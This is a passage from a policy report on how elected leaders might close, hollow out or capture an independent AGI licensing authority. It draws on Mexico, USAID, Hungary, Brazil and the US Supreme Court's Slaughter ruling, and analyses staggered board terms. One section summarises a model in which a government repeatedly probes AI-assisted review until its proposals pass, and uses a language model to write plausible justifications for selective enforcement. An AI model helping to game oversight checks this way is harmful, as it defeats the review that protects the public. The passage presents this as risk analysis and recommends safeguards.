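Another objection is that closing an agency usually requires a new statute, or a constitutional majority if the constitution protects the agency. Mexico's governing coalition was one vote short of the required two-thirds a week before the Senate decided, and it won with 86 votes, exactly the number it needed, according to Mexico News Daily's *Goodbye INAI*.

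A president can dismantle much of an agency without a vote in Congress, as Donald Trump's administration did with the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. President Kennedy created USAID in 1961, and a 1998 law recognised it as a separate agency. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. On 3 February the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that he had become USAID's acting head, and staff in Washington were told to stay away from its headquarters. By 10 March Rubio had cancelled about 5,200 contracts, or 83 percent of USAID's programmes, and planned to run the remaining thousand or so through the State Department.

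On 18 March a federal judge found that the shutdown probably violated the Constitution, in part because Congress had created the agency by law. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. That same day, the State Department notified Congress that it would absorb some of USAID's functions by 1 July, end the rest and eliminate nearly all the agency's jobs. USAID stopped running aid programmes on 1 July 2025, although Congress had passed no law to abolish it.

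Mexico's government kept most of the functions when it changed the law, whereas the United States government dropped most of USAID's functions without changing the law. Under the definitions used here, USAID is therefore an extreme case of hollowing out, although newspapers usually called it a closure. The case is an imperfect guide to an AGI authority because USAID was not a regulator, its head had no protection from dismissal, and most of the people who depended on it lived abroad and could not vote. But it shows that a statute alone may not preserve an agency when the president controls its money and staff and the courts do not stop him in time.

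### Ignore, dismantle, bypass or merge

Andrés Mejía Acosta, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, told Gultasli in *State Erosion Is Faster Than State Building and Harder to Reverse* that populists deliberately weaken state agencies because the agencies obstruct a more personal style of government. He treats closure as one of several methods, saying that populists may "ignore, dismantle, bypass, or merge" such agencies. His example is Coneval, which measured whether Mexico's social programmes reduced poverty. The government weakened it and put conditions on its funding, and later abolished it. In his view, a leader who wants to use poverty programmes to reward supporters is better off if nobody measures the programmes' results.

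A leader with the same motive might dislike an AGI authority's test results even more than its power to refuse licences. He could ignore the results, let the army approve systems instead, or merge the authority into a ministry, all without having to argue in public that AI needs no oversight.

Hollowing out also works against officials who have strong legal protection. For *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance*, Bersch and Lotta (2023) interviewed more than a hundred Brazilian officials about Bolsonaro's presidency. Brazil's federal civil servants are experts with secure jobs, and at first they resisted him successfully. His government then learned to rewrite their working rules and pressure individuals, until many kept silent and did what it wanted. The environmental agencies survived but became less able to protect the Amazon, and satellite images suggest that forest loss in 2022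 was about twice its earlier average. Bersch and Lotta sought out officials who had resisted, so their interviews are better evidence of how the pressure worked than of how common it was.

Mejía Acosta worries most that a government can very quickly dismantle a state that took decades or even centuries to build. Agencies that no longer function also cannot help restore democracy after the leader has gone. He and his colleagues are still studying how much of the damage is permanent.

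The effect of closing or weakening an AGI authority would depend largely on what happened to its staff. Mexico's decree transferred the abolished bodies' employees and records to their successors, so closing an agency by law does not necessarily destroy its expertise. Gradually cutting its budget and staff might do more harm, because AI companies would readily hire people who could test advanced systems. A later government could restore the authority's budget within a year, but it would have to recruit those people back and design new tests for the systems companies had built in the meantime.

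## The view that populists take over expert bodies

A leader who can choose who runs an AGI authority may have little reason to close it, since he can use its powers for himself. Scholars of public administration have described populist governments that treated older agencies this way. An authority that decides who may build the most capable AI systems would be more valuable to such a leader than most of those agencies.

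### Four ways to treat a bureaucracy

Bauer and Becker's *Democratic backsliding, populism, and public administration* (2020) classifies what populists do to officials after winning an election. Their German version, *Populistische Verwaltungspolitik* (2020), starts from the sociologist Max Weber's remark that rule in everyday life is mainly administration. A populist needs officials to carry out what he calls the people's will. But the officials he inherits consult interest groups, answer to parliament and follow rules that his opponents helped to write, so he will try to make them serve one leadership.

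How a populist leader takes over expert bodies depends on whether he sees the state as useful or as a burden, and on whether the country's administrative order is robust or fragile. According to Civil Service World, robustness depends mostly on how old and well established a democratic administration is. A leader's view of the state does not follow from his place on the left or right, since some right-wing populists want a bigger state.

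| | Fragile administration | Robust administration |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader sees the state as useful** | Capture (Orbán, Hungary) | Reform (Blocher, Switzerland) |
| **Leader sees the state as a burden** | Dismantling (Fujimori, Peru) | Sabotage (Trump's first term, United States) |

When Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary in 2010, he wanted the state to organise and protect a Christian and national culture. The administration he inherited was young and half reformed. His government cut local funding by 80 percent and set up regional offices under its own commissioners, who took over work from local authorities. It also introduced a new type of regulatory agency, which it could create by decree without a majority in parliament.

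Alberto Fujimori, president of Peru from 1990 to 2000, also inherited a fragile administration, but he wanted to shrink it. He dismissed large numbers of officials and disabled the parts of regulatory agencies that might obstruct privatisation. He captured some of what remained by filling key posts with two networks, one of friends and relatives and one of supposed experts. Bauer and Becker conclude that the administration became an important instrument of his power.

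Populists had less room to change robust administrations. Christoph Blocher of the Swiss People's Party, a federal minister from 2003 to 2007, had to govern in a broad coalition and could change little outside his own justice department. He admitted that the results were marginal. In his first term, Donald Trump appointed known critics of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to run them, and deliberately left other posts empty. But Congress refused to make the drastic budget cuts he wanted or to close several smaller agencies.

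Bauer and Becker chose these cases as typical examples of the four strategies, so the cases illustrate the classification but don't test it. Blocher is an awkward example of someone who sees the state as useful, because he counted cuts in state activity and in his own staff among his greatest successes. Bauer and Becker call their table a first approximation. It leaves out, for example, whether the leader's party can change the constitution and how officials respond to the leader.

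The table also has no category for a leader who creates a new body alongside an existing one. Civil Service World described Boris Johnson's British government doing this during the pandemic. NHS Test and Trace employed tens of thousands of people through private contractors and controlled £22 billion of public spending, and its head was neither a minister nor a civil servant.

### A leader who wants a strong state in AI

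A populist might want the state to direct AI development, perhaps to support a national company, arm the military or control what chatbots tell citizens. This would put him in the top row of the table. Bauer and Becker's reasoning implies that he would capture a fragile AGI authority and settle for gradual reform of a robust one.

An AGI authority is hard to classify this way, because Bauer and Becker classify the administration of a whole country, and an authority founded in an old democracy would still be new. Its staff would have few traditions to defend, and courts would not yet have settled what its statute means. The country's courts and legislature could block an unlawful dismissal or restore a budget, but they would find it harder to stop a lawful appointment that changed the authority from within.

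A leader may also want a small state in general and a strong one in AI. Bauer and Becker treat the two views of the state as ends of a scale, with most populists somewhere between them, but one leader can hold different views of different agencies. He might cut environmental inspectors and, in the same budget, enlarge the office that controls advanced chips. A record of sabotaging other agencies would therefore be weak evidence that he meant to sabotage the chip office.

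### How a leader takes control

Bauer and Becker drew their list of methods from the early years of fascist rule in Italy, Germany, Austria and Portugal. They stress that today's populists differ from fascists in many ways, but find that both reject pluralism. The governments they studied centralised administrative structures, moved resources to loyal units, replaced staff, demanded loyalty to the leadership and avoided outside control.

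Ordinary governments do milder versions of all this, which makes capture hard to identify early. Bauer and Becker borrow a test from the political scientist Ernst Fraenkel, who thought that a democracy needs a "non-controversial sector" of basic rules that every party respects. By this test, a new government may replace senior officials, but it may not try to stop the next government from doing the same.

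A leader would normally begin with appointments, because these require no change in the law. The new head of an AGI authority could set its priorities and choose the senior staff who prepare its decisions. Bauer's *Populist governments as a threat from within the state* describes how Jair Bolsonaro placed hundreds of loyalists from the armed forces in management posts across the Brazilian federal administration, where they remained after he left office.

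A populist leader will want to remove existing officials who have years left to serve. In 2010, Hungary's parliament passed a law to let the government dismiss civil servants without giving a reason. The constitutional court struck it down, but other measures revived its main idea, and loyalty to the government later became an official criterion in staff appraisals.

Acting heads are useful to a leader when the legislature would reject his preferred nominee. An acting head typically takes over without a confirmation vote and can lose the post at any time, which makes her more dependent on the leader than a confirmed head. A leader who wants a weak agency can leave the top post empty, as Trump often did in his first term, while one who wants control will fill it with a series of temporary loyalists.

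A populist leader can change an agency through its budget and staffing without changing its statute. Bauer and Becker point out that structural reforms often need other institutions' consent, while leaders can mostly move money and people on their own. The head of an AGI authority might transfer forty scientists from the testing laboratory to a new office for national projects, run by one of the leader's allies. That would weaken the laboratory without changing its legal powers. A legislature that controls spending in detail can prevent some of this.

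The leader can also put pressure on the staff who remain. Bauer, Peters and colleagues, in their *Introduction* to a 2021 book on populists and bureaucracies, mention withholding information from units and overloading them with administrative demands. Reorganisations and transfers drove many American officials to resign during Trump's first term. His Schedule F order would have turned a large part of the career civil service into political appointees, whom he could dismiss for failing to support his goals. He left office in 2021 before carrying it out, and revived the plan after his return.

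A government that controls an authority's staff can have the rules enforced selectively. Suppose two companies each report a dangerous incident three weeks late. The authority fines the company whose owner finances the opposition and sends a private warning to the other, whose owner is a friend of the president. Either decision would look reasonable on its own. An outsider would have to compare many cases to find the pattern, and most of the files would be confidential.

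Finally, the head can reinterpret the authority's mandate. If the statute requires her to prevent "serious harm to the public", she might decide that a chatbot which criticises the government spreads disinformation, and that disinformation is a serious harm. The company could go to court and might well win, but a case can take years, and in the meantime the company may find it cheaper to change the chatbot.

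All these methods work better when outsiders can't see them. Orbán's government reduced the role of Hungary's parliamentary ombudsman and weakened or dissolved the forums where social groups could put their views to officials. In an AGI authority, the leader would have a ready excuse for secrecy, since some test results really would be dangerous to publish.

### A board with seven members

Fixed terms are the usual protection against capture by appointment. Suppose an AGI authority has a seven-member board that needs four votes for any decision. Members serve seven years, and one term ends every year. A hostile president takes office for a four-year term with no supporters on the board and no power to dismiss its members. If nobody leaves early and the legislature accepts his nominees, he gains one seat a year and reaches a majority with the fourth vacancy, near the end of his term.

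The same terms later protect his appointees. If an opponent succeeds him after four years, she first fills the three seats he did not fill, then has to wait another year for one of his appointees to leave.

| End of year | Earlier members | Hostile president's members | Successor's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
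| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

His majority would therefore last for almost all of her term. Staggered terms slow every president's efforts to change the board, including efforts to repair it.

If the president can dismiss members freely, he has a majority as soon as four replacements can sit. That might take a few weeks, or months if the legislature has to confirm them. He can stop the board from acting much sooner, because dismissing four members on his first day leaves three, who can't reach four votes. If the statute lets companies train and release systems unless the board forbids it, the board can no longer stop them. If the statute requires the board's permission, all new work stops, and the companies will press the legislature to confirm his nominees quickly.

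Many boards also have a party-balance rule, for example that no more than four of the seven members may belong to the same party. This would stop the president from giving his party a fifth seat, but not from gaining a majority, because four votes are enough. He could also fill the other three seats with loyal independents, or with members of the opposition party who agree with him. If he can dismiss members, he might leave those seats empty, since the rule limits one party's share but does not guarantee seats to another.

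A balance rule could even speed up a takeover. A president from an established party might inherit a board with four members from the rival party and three from his own. If his party's members are loyal to him personally, he can gain a majority by replacing just one of the other four when that member leaves.

The rule is most useful when it puts real opponents on the board who can see the files and publish dissents. Even if they lost every vote, they could tell the public that the authority was treating companies unequally. Real opponents would be more likely to be appointed if opposition leaders chose the minority members. Requiring five votes for a decision would keep the hostile president from gaining control until the fifth vacancy, after the next election, but it would also let any three members block an order to stop a dangerous training run.

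### When capture is worth more than closure

A simple model helps to explain the leader's choice. It is this report's own, and nobody has measured its terms. The leader prefers capture when:

*value of the controlled body − cost of taking it > value of its absence − cost of closing it*

If both sides are negative, he leaves the authority alone.

Three powers would make control of an AGI authority unusually valuable:

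- **Licensing.** The owners of a company that has spent billions on a system have a strong reason to please whoever can refuse its release.
- **Access to models.** The leader could learn what new systems can do before the public or foreign governments did, and might press the companies to let his own officials use them.
- **Incident data.** The leader could publish a rival's failures just before it tried to raise money, and keep a friend's secret.

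Few agencies offer so much. Mexico's Coneval, for instance, could embarrass the government by measuring poverty but had no licences to grant.

Having no authority would also benefit the leader, since no official could then stop a project he favoured. But the best argument for expecting capture is that an authority he controls gives him most of this benefit, because it can approve his friends' systems and refuse his enemies'.

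Closing the authority still has some advantages. A leader who expects to lose the next election may fear that his successor will use it against him, and closing it removes that danger for a while. He also avoids responsibility for approving a system that later causes a disaster. If the legislature lets him move the authority's powers to a minister, as in Mexico, he may lose little except the appearance of independent approval.

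A leader's losses from taking over or closing an authority matter as much as his gains. Suppose a controlled authority is worth 10 units to him and having no authority is worth 7, but he loses 4 by taking it over and 5 by closing it. Capture leaves him with 6 and closure with 2, so he takes it over. Strong protection from dismissal might raise the loss from capture to 9. Capture would then leave him with 1, so he would close the authority instead. He would leave it alone only if he also lost more than he gained by closing it, for example if capture lost him 11 and closure 8. If a founder protects the board from dismissal but lets an ordinary majority repeal the statute, the leader may therefore close the authority rather than take it over.

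In the model, the leader calculates calmly and knows the drawbacks of each strategy in advance. Real leaders often misjudge these drawbacks, and some attack agencies out of anger or to please supporters. Leaders can also combine the strategies, by capturing the licensing office and closing the laboratory.

### What a later government inherits

The people who build an oversight system do not choose who will eventually run it. Peterson (2026) models this problem formally in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. The model uses no data, and it concerns AI that governments use in their own administration rather than agencies that regulate AI companies. Its central argument still applies to any authority that decides by fixed tests and written criteria.

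The model has three stages. A state first creates safeguards, such as independent review. Under pressure to save money, it then hands many administrative decisions to AI systems. Because these systems make unpredictable errors, officials add thresholds, standard reasons and records so that anyone checking a decision can see whether it follows the law. Finally, a new government takes over. If its aims are authoritarian, it can submit a proposal, see whether it passes review or is flagged, revise it and try again. Peterson calls the boundary between proposals that pass and those that are flagged the "alignment surface".

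Breaking the law openly is risky for the new government, because the records make violations easy to find. It looks instead for actions in the grey area of the law that pass review but weaken the limits on its power. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that it finds one is:

*p = 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs*

Here *x* is the share of decisions that go through the system, *s* is how standardised the review is, and *μ₀* is the vulnerability that would exist anyway. The term *η* is smaller when safeguards are stronger.

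In an invented example, *μ₀* is 0.05 and *η* is 1. If the system handles a fifth of decisions and standardisation is at half its maximum, the probability is about 14 percent. If the system handles four-fifths of decisions and standardisation is at 0.9, the probability rises to about 54 percent. If safeguards cut *η* to 0.25, the probability in the second case falls to about 21 percent.

At first, standardisation mainly prevents open abuse, because overseers can compare a decision with a clear rule. Once the obvious violations have gone, further standardisation adds less protection and makes the system easier for insiders to learn. Beyond some point, the advantage to insiders can outweigh the added protection. This result depends largely on Peterson's assumptions, and he acknowledges that it may disappear if clearer rules shrink the grey area fast enough.

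The paper includes a stylised case, close to an AGI authority, in which a government wants to quietly turn a regulator against its opponents. In a traditional agency, the government must persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. If the agency relies on a language model to review cases, the government has fewer people to persuade. The model can produce plausible justifications for thousands of decisions, and officials can revise each justification until it passes.

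If an AGI authority had spent ten years refusing licences, and courts had upheld most of its refusals, a new head could study those rulings to learn which reasons judges accept. She could then refuse a licence to an enemy of the president in the same words her predecessors used about a truly dangerous system.

In Peterson's model, better records for outside overseers always reduce the risk, while review criteria that insiders can reuse increase it. He does not conclude that governments should avoid rules and records. He recommends limiting how many attempts officials can make, separating evaluators from those who carry out decisions, and making abuses quick to reverse. An AGI authority might apply this by keeping its testing laboratory apart from its licensing office, and by giving courts or parliament the full test records. These protections need money, staff and often new laws, so Peterson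 expects them to arrive later than the systems they are meant to control. Later governments may repair only part of what they inherit, because rebuilding is expensive.

### Would the experts stay?

The main objection to this view is that a captured authority might not be worth having, because its testers could easily leave for better-paid work. The scientists who care most about honest results are the most likely to resign. The leader might then control a laboratory whose remaining staff can't tell whether a system is dangerous. According to Bauer and Becker, Orbán's personnel policies made officials insecure and the Hungarian administration less effective and less neutral. In ECPS's *Populist Actors Boost State Capacity for Some, While Undermining It Overall*, Edward Knudsen says that populists in power rarely improve the state's capacity and often plunder it.

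However, many of the experts might stay. Bauer and colleagues cite a study of Ronald Reagan's presidency that found most American officials complied with his policies, even though he wanted to shrink the government they worked for. Some officials also believe they have a duty to serve whoever wins an election. Bauer and Becker acknowledge that Reagan respected the basic rules, so his case may not be a good guide to what happens under a more radical leader. Brazil under Bolsonaro is a closer comparison. Officials there resisted at first, but their resistance faded under pressure.

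The leader could also replace those who leave. Fujimori had his network of supposed experts, and Bauer and colleagues note that some populists bring in outside specialists to avoid relying on career officials. For an AGI authority, the obvious recruits would come from AI companies friendly to the leader. They might be very competent, but they would have reasons to favour their former employers, so the authority would be captured by the industry as well as by the leader.

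A more important reply is that the authority's powers need different amounts of expertise. The authority needs excellent scientists to find a hidden danger in a new model, but very few to delay a licence, send inspectors to a rival's data centre or leak an incident report. A leader who mainly wants to reward and punish companies can do so after losing much of the laboratory, while one who wants AI to strengthen the army or the economy needs to keep most of it. The second leader has reason to treat the scientists well and interfere in only a few decisions, which would also make the capture harder to notice.

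The loss of expertise would also take time to show. An authority with a good reputation could keep issuing certificates for years after its best testers had left, and the public could not easily tell that the tests had become worthless. In that respect, a captured authority could be more dangerous than a closed one, because people would use systems they believed had been checked.

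## The view that elected leaders should direct expert bodies

Suppose an AGI authority has spent six years approving ever larger training runs. A presidential candidate promises to stop them and wins, but the authority's board keeps approving them because his predecessor chose its members and their terms have years left. He replaces the board and orders a halt. Scholars of capture warn about these methods, but he has kept his promise to voters, and the board members who had blocked him were never elected.

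On this view, much of what critics call the capture of expert bodies is democratic control by elected leaders. Some American lawyers argue that the Constitution requires such control. The legal scholar Elena Kagan has argued that it makes agencies more accountable and more energetic. The economist Dani Rodrik has argued that some limits on elected governments mainly protect narrow interests.

### One person to blame

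The unitary executive theory is the claim that all executive power in the United States belongs to the elected president. Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a president and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. He cannot execute every law alone, so he needs officers, who use his power and have none of their own. He answers to voters for how they use it, so he must be able to dismiss any officer he no longer trusts. The Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter*, its June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

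Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote for the majority, relied on Alexander Hamilton's warning that putting several people in charge tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". An AGI authority with a seven-member board could have this problem. If it voted four to three to license a system that later shut down a hospital network, the majority would blame the test data and the dissenters would say they had objected. The president would say, correctly, that he could not have dismissed any of them for a mistaken judgment, so angry voters would have nobody to vote against.

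The historical evidence comes mostly from 1789, when the first Congress debated who could remove the secretary of foreign affairs. The House deleted a clause saying that the president could, because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power. Roberts takes this as agreement that the Constitution had already given the president that power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that the House was debating whether the president had such a power at all, and never decided whether Congress could limit it. Both sides rely on interpretation because the Constitution does not say whether the president can remove officers.

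The theory gives one official all the executive power but leaves Congress to make laws and courts to judge cases. A populist in Müller's sense, by contrast, thinks he has no legitimate opponents anywhere. A president who believed this could still use the theory to defend himself in court.

### Accountability and energy

Kagan had worked in Bill Clinton's White House before she published *Presidential Administration* in the Harvard Law Review in 2001. She described how Clinton treated the agencies' work as his own, publicly ordering them to write particular rules and announcing the results himself. She thought this helped voters see who was responsible for a rule. She also thought it made the agencies more active, since a president with a national electorate and little time in office has good reason to push officials who would otherwise do little.

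She did not think the Constitution required any of this, and she accepted that Congress could place some agencies beyond the president's direction. Now a Supreme Court justice, she joined Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter*. Roberts quoted her article against her, using a passage where she wrote that shielding an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it. The passage supports his claim that independent agencies are not free of politics. But it is consistent to think that presidents should usually direct agencies and that Congress may make exceptions.

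Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, described the background of William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner whose dismissal led the Court to approve independent agencies in 1935. Humphrey was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race, and his main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to the Republican Party and close ties to timber companies that the FTC had investigated. If independent boards often contain people like Humphrey, insulating them protects one politician's appointees from the next and gives the public little expertise in return.

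### Whom a constraint protects

In *Is Populism Necessarily Bad Economics?* (2018), Rodrik makes an argument that does not depend on American law. He distinguishes two reasons why a government might give power to an independent body. One is to stop a majority from harming itself later. For example, politicians who might cut interest rates before an election let a central bank set them instead. The other is to lock in the gains of a group that is briefly in power. Rodrik thinks the first kind of constraint is desirable and the second much less desirable, so a populist who loosens the second kind may do some good. He is far more wary of leaders who reject limits on their political power.

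An AGI authority could easily begin as the second kind, already captured by industry. Suppose three large companies help to draft its statute. Testing for a licence costs $200 million, and most board members come from those companies and serve for ten years. Voters then elect a government that wants to let universities and smaller firms compete, and the board refuses to change the rules. The board's insulation preserves the capture, and dismissing the board might be the only quick way to end it.

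Many agencies both protect the public and shield established companies from competition. The same licence fee, for example, can pay for real safety tests and keep out competitors. A president who wants licences for his friends will accuse the board of serving the big companies, just as a sincere reformer would. His later actions are better evidence of his motives than the accusation. He might publish rules that cost less to follow and are open to any firm, or he might replace the favoured companies with others.

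### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

In 1926 the Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and it described the president's power over executive officers in very broad terms. The Court narrowed its view of that power nine years later in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed Humphrey two years into a seven-year term without giving any of the causes that the law required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

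The Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" because the commission filled in the details of a general law and heard cases under it. The Court concluded that the commissioners exercised no part of the executive power, so Congress could protect them from removal. Congress later created dozens of similar agencies. The Court began narrowing the precedent in 2010, and in 2020 it refused to extend the protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

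Donald Trump tightened his control over independent agencies before the Court had overruled any precedent. On 18 February 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, which required them to send significant draft rules to the White House for review, as ordinary departments had done for decades. The order also made the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of law binding on agency staff. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The following month he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

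One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three. Roberts pointed out that the FTC now enforces about 80 statutes. It writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and he called each of these an executive power.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court preserved the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal. It treated the Fed as following the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy in the early republic without full presidential control. Lisa Cook kept her seat because the president had not given her enough notice or a chance to answer his allegations, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

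Kagan had questioned this distinction a year earlier, when the Court drew it in an unsigned order. According to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025), she wrote that the Federal Reserve's independence rested on the same foundations as that of other agencies. Sotomayor argues in her dissent that if the founders knew even a suspicion of political meddling could ruin a currency, there is no reason to apply that lesson only to money. She also asks what happens when Congress gives the Federal Reserve powers that the early banks never had.

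An AGI authority has no precedent from the 1790s, so the exception is unlikely to apply to it. Giving the authority's powers to the Federal Reserve would immediately raise Sotomayor's second question.

### Designing an authority under the new law

Staggered terms and party-balance rules would give little protection to an American authority that licensed AI companies, since the president could very likely dismiss its heads. After the president dismissed the FTC's Democratic members in 2025, it had only Republican members.

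Congress may still create independent bodies to assist its work. The majority cites an older ruling that such a body can hold powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore split the authority in two. A laboratory with protected leaders would test systems and report to Congress, while an office under the president would grant or refuse licences. The president could ignore the laboratory's findings but could not easily rewrite them. It is less clear whether the laboratory could force a company to hand over a model, because compelling a private firm could count as executing the law.

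Whether the authority's scientists can be removed is also unsettled. Jones Day (2026) notes that *Slaughter* does not directly address lower-ranking officers and civil servants but "opens the door" to arguments that they, too, are removable. A later ruling could end a chief scientist's job security.

When the Court strikes down a protection from dismissal, it has usually left the rest of the agency in place. If Congress would rather have no agency than one the president controls, it would have to say so explicitly in the founding statute. Gorsuch also warns that powers are easier to give than to recover. Congress can delegate them by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep them will veto their repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Licensing powers that expire every five years unless Congress renews them would avoid this problem, but oversight could lapse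 if Congress is deadlocked.

All this is American constitutional law. A country with a different constitution can still give an AGI authority fixed terms that bind its head of government.

### Why voters should decide about AI

Gorsuch observes that policymaking almost always requires trade-offs between competing values, even when technical experts do it. An AGI authority would face many such trade-offs. Its scientists might estimate that a new system has a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a mass poisoning, and that it would bring forward several cancer treatments by two years. Tests cannot determine whether the benefit justifies the risk, how much unemployment is tolerable, or whether the army should have a system that the public is not allowed to use.

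People who hold this view think the high stakes of decisions about AGI strengthen the case for elected control. A mistake about AGI might affect everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a mistake about toy safety affects only some families. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, complains that FTC members could set policy and judge cases with "no meaningful check on their power". That complaint would be stronger against officials who controlled the world's most capable AI systems.

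Long terms could also leave expert bodies relying on outdated ideas. A Federal Reserve governor serves a 14-year term, and a member of an AGI board with the same term might still be applying ideas about risk that most researchers had given up a decade earlier. An elected president can change course sooner. A president can also act quickly in an emergency, which might favour bodies close to the White House, such as the Super Intelligence Force, whose head Trump named in October 2026.

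However, elections are a crude means of control. A voter has one vote for president and may base it on taxes or immigration, whatever she thinks about AI licences. An American president in his second term cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party. If the authority's test results are secret, voters may not know there is anything to punish. The argument works best for broad choices that a candidate has put before the public, such as whether to pause large training runs, and much less well for the many small decisions that follow.

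### The pluralist reply

Pluralists answer that members of Congress are elected too, and that they wrote the laws that protected commissioners from dismissal. Sotomayor counts more than a dozen presidents who accepted that arrangement. She argues that the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully extends to the law on when a commissioner may be dismissed. She agrees that responsiveness matters, but thinks continuity and impartial administration do too, and would let Congress and the president decide how to balance all three.

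She also argues that the old protections left presidents plenty of influence. Presidents chose the FTC's chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss members for neglect or misconduct, and the commission's priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next. If that is right, the power to dismiss members at will only moderately increases a president's control over general policy. It increases his influence over individual cases much more, because he can dismiss a commissioner who refuses him a favour. Slaughter made a similar point to NPR, saying that independence lets boards decide "on the merits", according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

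Gorsuch shares part of this worry, although he voted with the majority. He imagines a business out of favour with the White House that might survive an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but then face a new FTC rule against one of its practices, followed by a prosecution for an offence that a third agency has just defined. He also mentions the head of the FCC, who in September 2025 threatened broadcasters with further action by his agency over a late-night host's remarks. Gorsuch would move lawmaking back to Congress and trials back to the courts, whereas Sotomayor would have kept the commissioners' protection from removal.

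Both sides accept some selective enforcement. Roberts writes that a president may decide which violations to pursue and how aggressively, and no pluralist thinks an agency can prosecute everyone. A president may therefore tell an AGI authority to concentrate on biological risks, but winning an election does not entitle him to use the law against an opponent by telling it to concentrate on the company whose owner paid for that opponent's campaign. The two sides disagree mainly about how to prevent such abuse. Supporters of presidential control rely on courts, Congress and the next election to punish it, while pluralists want officials who can refuse to take part in it.

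### Telling direction from capture

An outsider rarely knows why a president gave an order, but can look at how he gave it and whom it affected.

Published instructions are the easiest sign to check. A president who is directing policy has little reason to hide it, and Kagan's case for accountability depends on the president being open, since voters can't blame him for an order they never hear about. Before he knows which companies will fail a certain test, he might announce that the authority will refuse any system that fails it. A private telephone call about one pending licence is more suspicious. Some instructions will involve real secrets, but the authority could still give them to a court or a legislative committee and publish them later. Even published instructions are not conclusive evidence, because a confident leader may favour his allies openly.

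Equal treatment is more telling but harder to measure. Suppose that in three years the authority receives 40 late incident reports, half of them from companies friendly to the government. It issues fines over two of the friendly companies' reports and 11 of the others. That would suggest favoritism, unless the other reports were much later or concealed worse accidents. An AGI authority might also oversee only five or six leading developers, too few for statistics to prove much. Investigators would have to compare the authority's written reasons in similar cases and check whether it ever ruled against one of the president's friends when doing so hurt the president's interests.

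An authority that the president directs should also be able to explain its decisions to the legislature, including members of the opposition. Its head could report every licence refused, every recommendation from her scientists that she overruled and every contact with the president's office about a particular company. Such duties probably remain lawful in the United States, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies. An authority that stopped reporting, or briefed only the governing party, would give up the accountability that justified the president's control.

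Finally, a successor should be able to reverse what the president has done. She can withdraw a priority, reopen a refused application or appoint a new head, but she can't recover test records that officials have destroyed, and she may be unable to escape a 20-year contract that gives one company the state's computing power. AI complicates this test because some honest decisions are also permanent. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no later government can recall the copies, whether the president approved the release to help a friend or because he sincerely thought it was safe.

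## What populist governments have done to central banks and regulators

Central banks provide the best evidence on how populist governments treat independent experts, because researchers can compare dozens of countries over several decades. But this evidence is better for studying capture than abolition, because a country with its own currency needs someone to set interest rates. Even a leader who hates the central bank will usually want to control it rather than close it, whereas he could more easily do without a body that licenses AI systems.

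### Pressure without a change in the law

The great majority of central banks are independent in law, and governments rarely change their statutes. Public attacks on the banks are much more common. Gavin and Manger (2023) point out in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* that these attacks are puzzling, since a government could instead threaten the bank in private, rewrite its statute or, in most countries, dismiss its governor.

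They explain the attacks with a model in which the government, the central bank and the financial market bargain much as states do in an international crisis. A public quarrel is risky for the government because investors may sell the country's bonds or currency. In such models, a government that starts a quarrel anyway shows that it is determined, and the other side may give way to avoid something worse.

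A hypothetical example shows how a government's public attack can lead a central bank to cut interest rates without any change to its statute or governor. Suppose the bank sees a one in ten chance that the government is determined enough to punish it for refusing a cut. The bank rates the harm from punishment at 4 and the harm from a cut it considers unwise at 1. The expected harm from refusing is 0.4, so the bank refuses. The government then attacks it in public. If nine in ten determined governments would do this, but only one in ten of the others, the bank should now put the chance that the government is determined at one half. The expected harm from refusing rises to 2, so the bank cuts rates. If investors punished such attacks so severely that even determined governments kept quiet, the bank would have no reason to change its mind.

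Gavin and Manger tested their prediction by training a computer program to find mentions of public pressure on central banks in more than 9,000 analyst reports covering 1996 to 2018. They measured populism using ratings of political parties' rhetoric. Governments of many kinds tried to influence their central banks, but populist ones were far more likely to do so in public, unless financial markets held them back. Populist pressure was associated with lower interest rates and higher inflation, but pressure from other governments was not. According to Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds*, the most populist governments obtained cuts of 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points).

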